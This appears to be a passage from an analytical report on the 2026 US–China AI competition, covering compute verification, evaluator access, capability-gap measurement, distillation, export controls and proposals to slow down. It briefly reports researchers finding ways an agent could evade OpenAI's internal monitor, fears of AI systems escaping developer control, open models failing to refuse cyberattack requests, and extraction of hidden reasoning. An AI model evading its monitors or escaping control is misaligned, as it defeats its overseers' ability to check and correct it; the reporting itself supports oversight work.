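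A limit on each country's total number of chips would be easier to check, because hiding a large violation would mean hiding many chips. It would also restrict the many uses of AI that neither government objects to.

### Does concentration breed secrecy?

Putting chips in a few huge sites makes them easier to count. Epoch AI's list of sites misses about half of the world's AI computing capacity, probably because much of it is in smaller places that nobody has had reason to photograph. If China did move most of its chips to a single zone, as AI 2027 predicted, foreign governments would have a much better idea of how many it had. China's hundreds of scattered data centres are harder to inspect.

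Outsiders learn less when one organisation controls everything. They know as much as they do about Abilene because its landlord, its chip owner and its user are three different companies, each with its own reasons to make announcements. VNET, the landlord of the largest known AI site in China, publishes accounts because it is listed in the United States. The DeepSeek leak also came from a meeting with investors. A ministry that owned the land, the chips and the models, and paid for them from its own budget, would have no landlords or shareholders to inform, so foreigners could learn almost nothing beyond what is visible from outside, such as the number of cooling towers.

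A private company can limit what outsiders see. SpaceX owns both Colossus sites and trains its own models, so outsiders depend largely on SpaceX to learn how it uses its share of Colossus 2.

If Chinese developers merged, outsiders would also lose sources of information. Liang thinks China spreads its resources thin across far too many companies building large models, while the United States has about three. He expects three or four serious Chinese competitors to remain. Fewer companies would then publish papers and pitch to investors, although inspectors would also have fewer to visit.

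### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders usually need the developer's permission to find out what a site's chips are doing. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. It compared the six to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

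People with inside access can find problems that outsiders can't see. Over three weeks, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several ways an agent could evade it. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all. It has since started monitoring them for its most capable models.

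The public may learn much less than the evaluators do. In November METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic's research was accelerating. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic's concern is plausible, because a competitor who learned that a particular method speeds up research would know to try it. But anyone checking a limit on AI research would need much the same evidence. A US–China agreement on such a limit would probably require inspectors who could see the evidence and keep it secret, and each government would have to trust them with its companies' best ideas.

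The American arrangements are also narrow. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to them voluntarily, and neither arrangement covers Google, Meta or SpaceX.

No Chinese developer is publicly known to have given outsiders comparable access. The closest equivalent may be the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab at Fudan University in Shanghai, which is building the means for third parties to evaluate models, according to South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China’s AI labs reveals* (2026). One of its founders, Dai Jiarun, argues that a model's risks depend less on its openness than on what it can do, how much it costs to run and what it has access to. Independent tests of finished models would help, but they would not show how a company uses unreleased ones.

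China's open weights make up for some of this. Anyone with enough chips can examine the inner workings of a published Chinese model, or strip out its safeguards to see what it could do without them. Nobody can do that to Claude or ChatGPT without the developer's help. But testers get the open model when everyone else does, and by then the developer can't take it back.

Chinese officials' talks about unreleased models suggest that they can find out more than the public can. But the new export register will add little information about safety, because it mainly records who is sending which technology to whom, for what purpose and at what price.

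AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. One government could use the channel to warn the other about an AI system that had escaped its developer's control, for example, but neither can check whether the other has left anything out.

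## Late 2026: how far apart the two countries are, and what sets the pace

In August 2026 Huawei's site at Horinger became as large as the world's largest AI data centre had been in August 2024. By that measure China is two years behind, but its best models trail the best American ones by only a few months.

A second calculation also puts the gap at about two years. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in the summer of 2026, about 14 times as many as Horinger. A 14-fold gap is about 3.8 doublings, and the largest site's capacity doubles about every seven months, so Horinger was about 27 months behind. The extra three months are mostly because Colossus 2 was ahead of the trend. VNET's site at Ulanqab, which is probably larger than Horinger, has about 123,000 H100-equivalents. That is a twelfth of the 1.475 million that Colossus 2 had in late November, which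 puts Ulanqab about 25 months behind.

### Measuring the gap between models

The usual way to measure the gap is to take a new Chinese model, find the American model that did about as well on the same tests, and count the months between their release dates. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. American models have led the index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven.

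The estimated gap depends partly on how it is measured. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index. But the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate 8 points is about seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 attributes such differences to developers releasing models in jumps, so that a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Comparing it with the next stronger American model makes the lag look too short, and comparing it with the next weaker one makes it look too long. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth curve to each country's models and compare the curves.

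The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), fits trend lines of this kind. It borrows a method from school exams, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), so it has a 50% chance when the task's difficulty equals its capability. CAISI chooses the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

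In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 800 on this scale against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so on a task where V4 has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 performed much like GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 had matched models only two months old. CAISI added tests that are not public, so no developer could have trained on them. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, although their scores on school mathematics contests were almost equal. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result, but it committed to a set of tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model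 properly.

Two months later the gap was smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the June release matched an American model from December overall and one from February at cyber tasks. Again, the developer rated its model higher than CAISI did. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

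Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, caused the most disagreement. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it was better at building the visible parts of websites than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest American models on general release. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* adds that K3 trailed only those two in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking. It quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whose report is called "China has caught up in frontier AI".

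K3 did much worse at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 tasks based on flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. K3 never took full control of a target, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire interprets these results as a lag of about six months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, also estimates a lag of about six months for the model as a whole, with a minimum of four months.

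K3 can be nearly level at web design and half a year behind at hacking, so a ranking of one skill can't settle the argument. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, may be similarly uneven. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that the model beat K3 on many tests and Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some. Lambert thinks it is probably narrower than either American model, and it can't process images.

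| Measured by | Chinese or open models | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months, or 4 at cyber tasks |
| thezvi | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 6 months (at least 4) |

Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. By mid-2026 the gap was probably about half a year.

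Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage instead, which makes it look tiny. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cited 2.7% in April, from Stanford University's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg analysts put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October and called it the lowest on record, though Stanford's figure six months earlier was lower. The three figures may not measure the same thing. A percentage also depends on how hard the tests are. For example, V4 was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest and 34 behind on PortBench.

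All of these figures compare publicly available models. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, partly to test for safety. If an American company holds its model back for three months and a Chinese company for a week, a six-month gap between released models would be a gap of almost nine months between finished ones. The government evaluations came before GPT-6 Astra and the other American models of autumn 2026, so nobody has yet measured the current gap in the same way.

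### Why the models are closer than the data centres

The size of a country's largest data centre would limit its models only if training them needed a data centre that large. By Cunningham's estimate, training Kimi K3 took about a twentieth as many operations as training Grok 4, which came out a year earlier. Horinger could have done the run in about six days if its chips achieved 30% of their rated speed. Even if the estimate is several times too low, the run would still have taken only weeks.

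Chinese developers run short of chips for experiments and for serving customers. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within four days of releasing K3 because it lacked computing capacity. The chip gap therefore affects how many people can use a Chinese model, and how many ideas its developer could try, more than whether the model exists.

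Chinese developers also get more from each computing operation. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many as K3, and Z.ai built it by training GLM-5.2 further on tasks instead of starting from scratch. CAISI found that, on five of seven sets of tasks, DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), contrasts the American laboratories' bet on superior hardware with a Chinese approach based on open development and rapid deployment.

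Efficiency of this kind spreads easily. A Chinese developer can read DeepSeek's papers, examine Moonshot's weights and buy some of what American laboratories use. Interconnects reports that American data companies sell Chinese developers simulated tasks for training models, though nobody knows how large this trade is.

The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to the development of Moonshot's K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The White House has gone further and said that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. On either account, comparing the largest site in each country leaves out computing that was crucial to one of China's best models.

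### How much comes from distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, lets a company benefit from computing that someone else paid for. Once an American model has produced an answer to a hard problem, a Chinese developer can reuse that answer in training as often as it likes.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which shows how Chinese developers use the output of US models to train their own. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Companies later wrote software to automate such work. This technique, called distillation, is generally legal and is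 also common outside China, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models to train competitors.

The scale has grown since then. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to a Fudan University memo (2026). In September it attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone and 3.4 million to Z.ai, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026).

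If each of the 23 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 46 billion, or about 0.1% of the 35 trillion that Cunningham assumes for K3's training. That is far too little to replace the main stage of training, which uses an enormous quantity of text. It could still contribute a great deal to the later stages, where the Shanghai team used barely ten thousand examples.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Anthropic similarly argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers but too few chips, and have kept up through distillation and gaps in the export controls. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one of several factors, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Moonshot credits changes to its model's design.

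Interconnects gives the best reason to doubt the official view. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's improvement to training on more, and more varied, practice tasks with more computing power. A developer can copy another model's answers, but it has to build its own practice environments and the systems to run thousands of them at once. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls, while they have reason to play down what they copied. On the public evidence, distillation probably shortened the gap by some months without being the main reason it shrank.

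### What the autumn 2026 measures change

Two of China's four ways of keeping up, renting chips abroad and distillation, became harder at almost the same time. The rental rule of 19 November lets Chinese companies use only about 750 H100s at a data centre abroad without a US licence. Running at 30% of their rated speed, 750 H100s would need about 20 months to repeat K3's training. The next day, according to Radar Digital, OpenAI reported that attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for distillation, had succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

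| What keeps the gap short | Effect of the autumn 2026 measures |
|---|---|
| Published methods and weights | None |
| Efficient training | None directly, and scarcity rewards it |
| Chips rented abroad | Severe, if Washington enforces the rule and grants few licences |
| Distillation | Harder with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, less so with others |

Some Chinese AI models are already behind schedule. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but has not, partly because of better protection against distillation, one person told Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Limits on computing could delay it until 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027.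 Tencent has said its next model will also be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

Moonshot is trying to get around both obstacles. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is trying to rent in Europe instead. Because the new rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States, moving to Europe won't help much unless suppliers get licences. Moonshot also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors, though a person familiar with the company said that capacity inside China couldn't make up the shortfall. For distillation, it has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't stop the practice by themselves.

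The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* is pessimistic about the companies' prospects. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. That would be a smaller change than it sounds, because CAISI measured an eight-month lag as recently as April. In effect, the tighter US limits on chip access would undo the progress Chinese developers made between spring and summer.

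Even that is open to doubt, because the most detailed reports of delay come from unnamed insiders, and companies that want licences or sympathy from Beijing may exaggerate. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters but, by the company's account, performs like models three or four times as large. But a year between flagships would leave Moonshot selling an ageing model while American companies release new ones every few months. The experts in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the curbs to hurt in the short term and to give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips.

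### Would one Chinese project go faster?

If chips become scarcer, Beijing might be tempted to pool them, as it does in AI 2027. DeepSeek has an estimated 1% of the world's AI computing, while all Chinese companies together can use about 14%. If half of that went to serving customers, a single national developer could still use about seven times as much as DeepSeek has. The computing behind frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a sevenfold increase would equal almost 15 months of growth.

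The merger would be a one-time gain. China's computing would grow no faster afterward, because Huawei would make the same number of chips. The merger also wouldn't put China far ahead of anyone, since OpenAI alone had about 60% as much computing at the end of 2025 as all Chinese companies could use in 2026.

A merger would also save Chinese companies from repeating one another's failed experiments. Publishing their methods already helps somewhat, but papers usually describe what worked, while researchers in a national laboratory could also share what failed.

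The past year's record is the best argument against merging the Chinese companies, because an official choosing one approach in 2025 would have had little basis for the choice. In November 2025 CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet. DeepSeek V4 held that position in April 2026, GLM-5.2 probably took it in June, Kimi K3 passed GLM-5.2 in July, and GLM-5.3 beat K3 on many tests in August. The lead changed four times in ten months among three companies with different strengths. Interconnects describes Moonshot as better at the main stage of training and Z.ai as better at the later stages.

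Competition also limits the damage from one company's mistakes. DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei's chips delayed only DeepSeek, while a national project ordered to use Chinese chips might have delayed the whole country. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) similarly argues that China has no single point of failure because dozens of companies build competitive models. One is the phone maker Xiaomi, whose models came to handle nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within a year. But cheap models attract traffic whether or not they are at the frontier, so Gul's list is better evidence of a crowded market than of dozens of frontier developers.

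Secrecy could also slow research. A secure project would have to divide its researchers into groups with different clearances, and would probably stop publishing. Ideas might then spread more slowly inside one Chinese organisation than they now do between rival companies through papers and open weights. A merger without the secrecy would avoid this, but would do less to stop American spies.

Pooling resources helps most when developers know what to build and lack only the means to build it, as the Soviet Union did when it copied the American atomic bomb. Chinese AI developers aren't in that position yet, because they train competitive models on modest amounts of computing and still disagree about the best methods. If frontier models came to need ten times as much computing as any one Chinese company had, the case for a merger would be stronger. Even then, Beijing could keep some competition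 by giving most of the chips to the two or three strongest companies.

### Does a lead in computing compound?

The half-year gap could change once AI does much of the research. A developer with more chips could run more AI researchers, and the methods they found would produce better AI researchers. David Feith, in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, expects computing power to be the decisive factor in the competition because bigger models and more experiments both need it.

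Some evidence now suggests that the cycle has started. In November 2026 METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that its AI agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that in October they completed an estimated 46% of these without help, up from 23% in March.

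Using AI for research takes a lot of computing power. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. A company giving 300 researchers that much would use $180 million of AI a year, more than a third of DeepSeek's annual revenue. DeepSeek would pay less than list price to run its own model, but each chip used for research is one fewer for serving customers.

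The gap could grow in two ways. In the first, Chinese developers keep reaching each American level six months later, but each level is further above the last. METR also found in November that the length of task AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a model six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's. If the doubling took seven months, it could handle tasks more than half as long. The difference in ability can therefore grow even if the gap in months holds steady or shrinks a little.

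In the second case, the delay itself gets longer. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer used to progress at the same speed, and the American one now moves twice as fast. After a year, the American developer will have made two years' worth of progress at the old rate and the Chinese developer one, so a six-month lead will have grown to 18 months. People usually mean this case when they talk about a lead that compounds. It requires the Chinese developer to get no comparable help from AI and to learn nothing from the American developer's results.

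Neither condition holds today. Chinese researchers have capable models of their own, and until this autumn the gap between released models was narrowing even as AI took on more of the research at American companies. AI also can't yet do every part of that research. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars of computing to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

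However, the narrowing of the gap up to summer 2026 is weak evidence about what comes next. It covers only released models, and methods that an AI finds inside Anthropic may not become public for months, if ever. As human ideas matter less, whoever is behind has less to learn from papers and from hiring people, and the number of chips matters more. The American measures of autumn 2026 came just as this shift was beginning, so if the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the measures or the shift caused it.

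### Rivalry and proposals to slow down

In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that both countries were racing to build stronger models while voicing concern about the risks. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*). Both supporters and opponents of slowing AI development can use that description to argue their case.

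In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes one of the most specific American proposals. He suggests that a developer should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. One such wait would use up a third to a half of a lead of about six months. The lead would be gone after two or three generations if American companies waited at each one and made up none of the time in between, while China never waited.

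That is the main argument against slowing down alone. Washington also couldn't confirm that China was slowing too, since a training run large enough to matter could fit in one building at Horinger. The Chinese models that caught up would also have weaker safeguards. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to develop working cyberattacks, it never refused in ten tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it either. Both are open-weight models, so nobody can withdraw them. On this view, if America paused, dangerous abilities would still arrive, but they would appear first in models that anyone can download and nobody monitors.

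Supporters of a slowdown can reply that Chinese developers are close behind partly because they follow the leaders. They can't distil a model that doesn't exist or learn from results that nobody has announced, so if the leaders slowed down, they probably would too, at least somewhat. The six-month gap in models also understates the American position. The United States is two years ahead in the size of its largest sites, and Nvidia's output is about 25 times Huawei's. If the new controls widen the gap in models to nine months, American companies could wait 90 days and still be at least as far ahead as they were last summer. Supporters might add that a lead is of little use if whoever holds it can never give up any of it for safety, and that losing control of an AI system would harm both countries whichever one built it.

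The second argument seems stronger for a short delay and the first for a long one. Waiting two or three months would reduce the American lead by about as much as the uncertainty in measuring it. A unilateral halt of a year would almost certainly let Chinese developers catch up with today's American models, even if they progressed more slowly than before.

A joint pause in training would avoid this problem but increase the American advantage in chips. At least some people in Beijing take the danger seriously. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control. But if both countries stopped training new models for six months while their factories kept working, Nvidia would make another 11 to 12 million H100-equivalents at 2026 rates, and Huawei fewer than half a million. American companies buy most of Nvidia's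 chips, so they would resume training with a larger advantage than before the pause. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to ask for limits on chips as well as on training, or for an end to the export controls.
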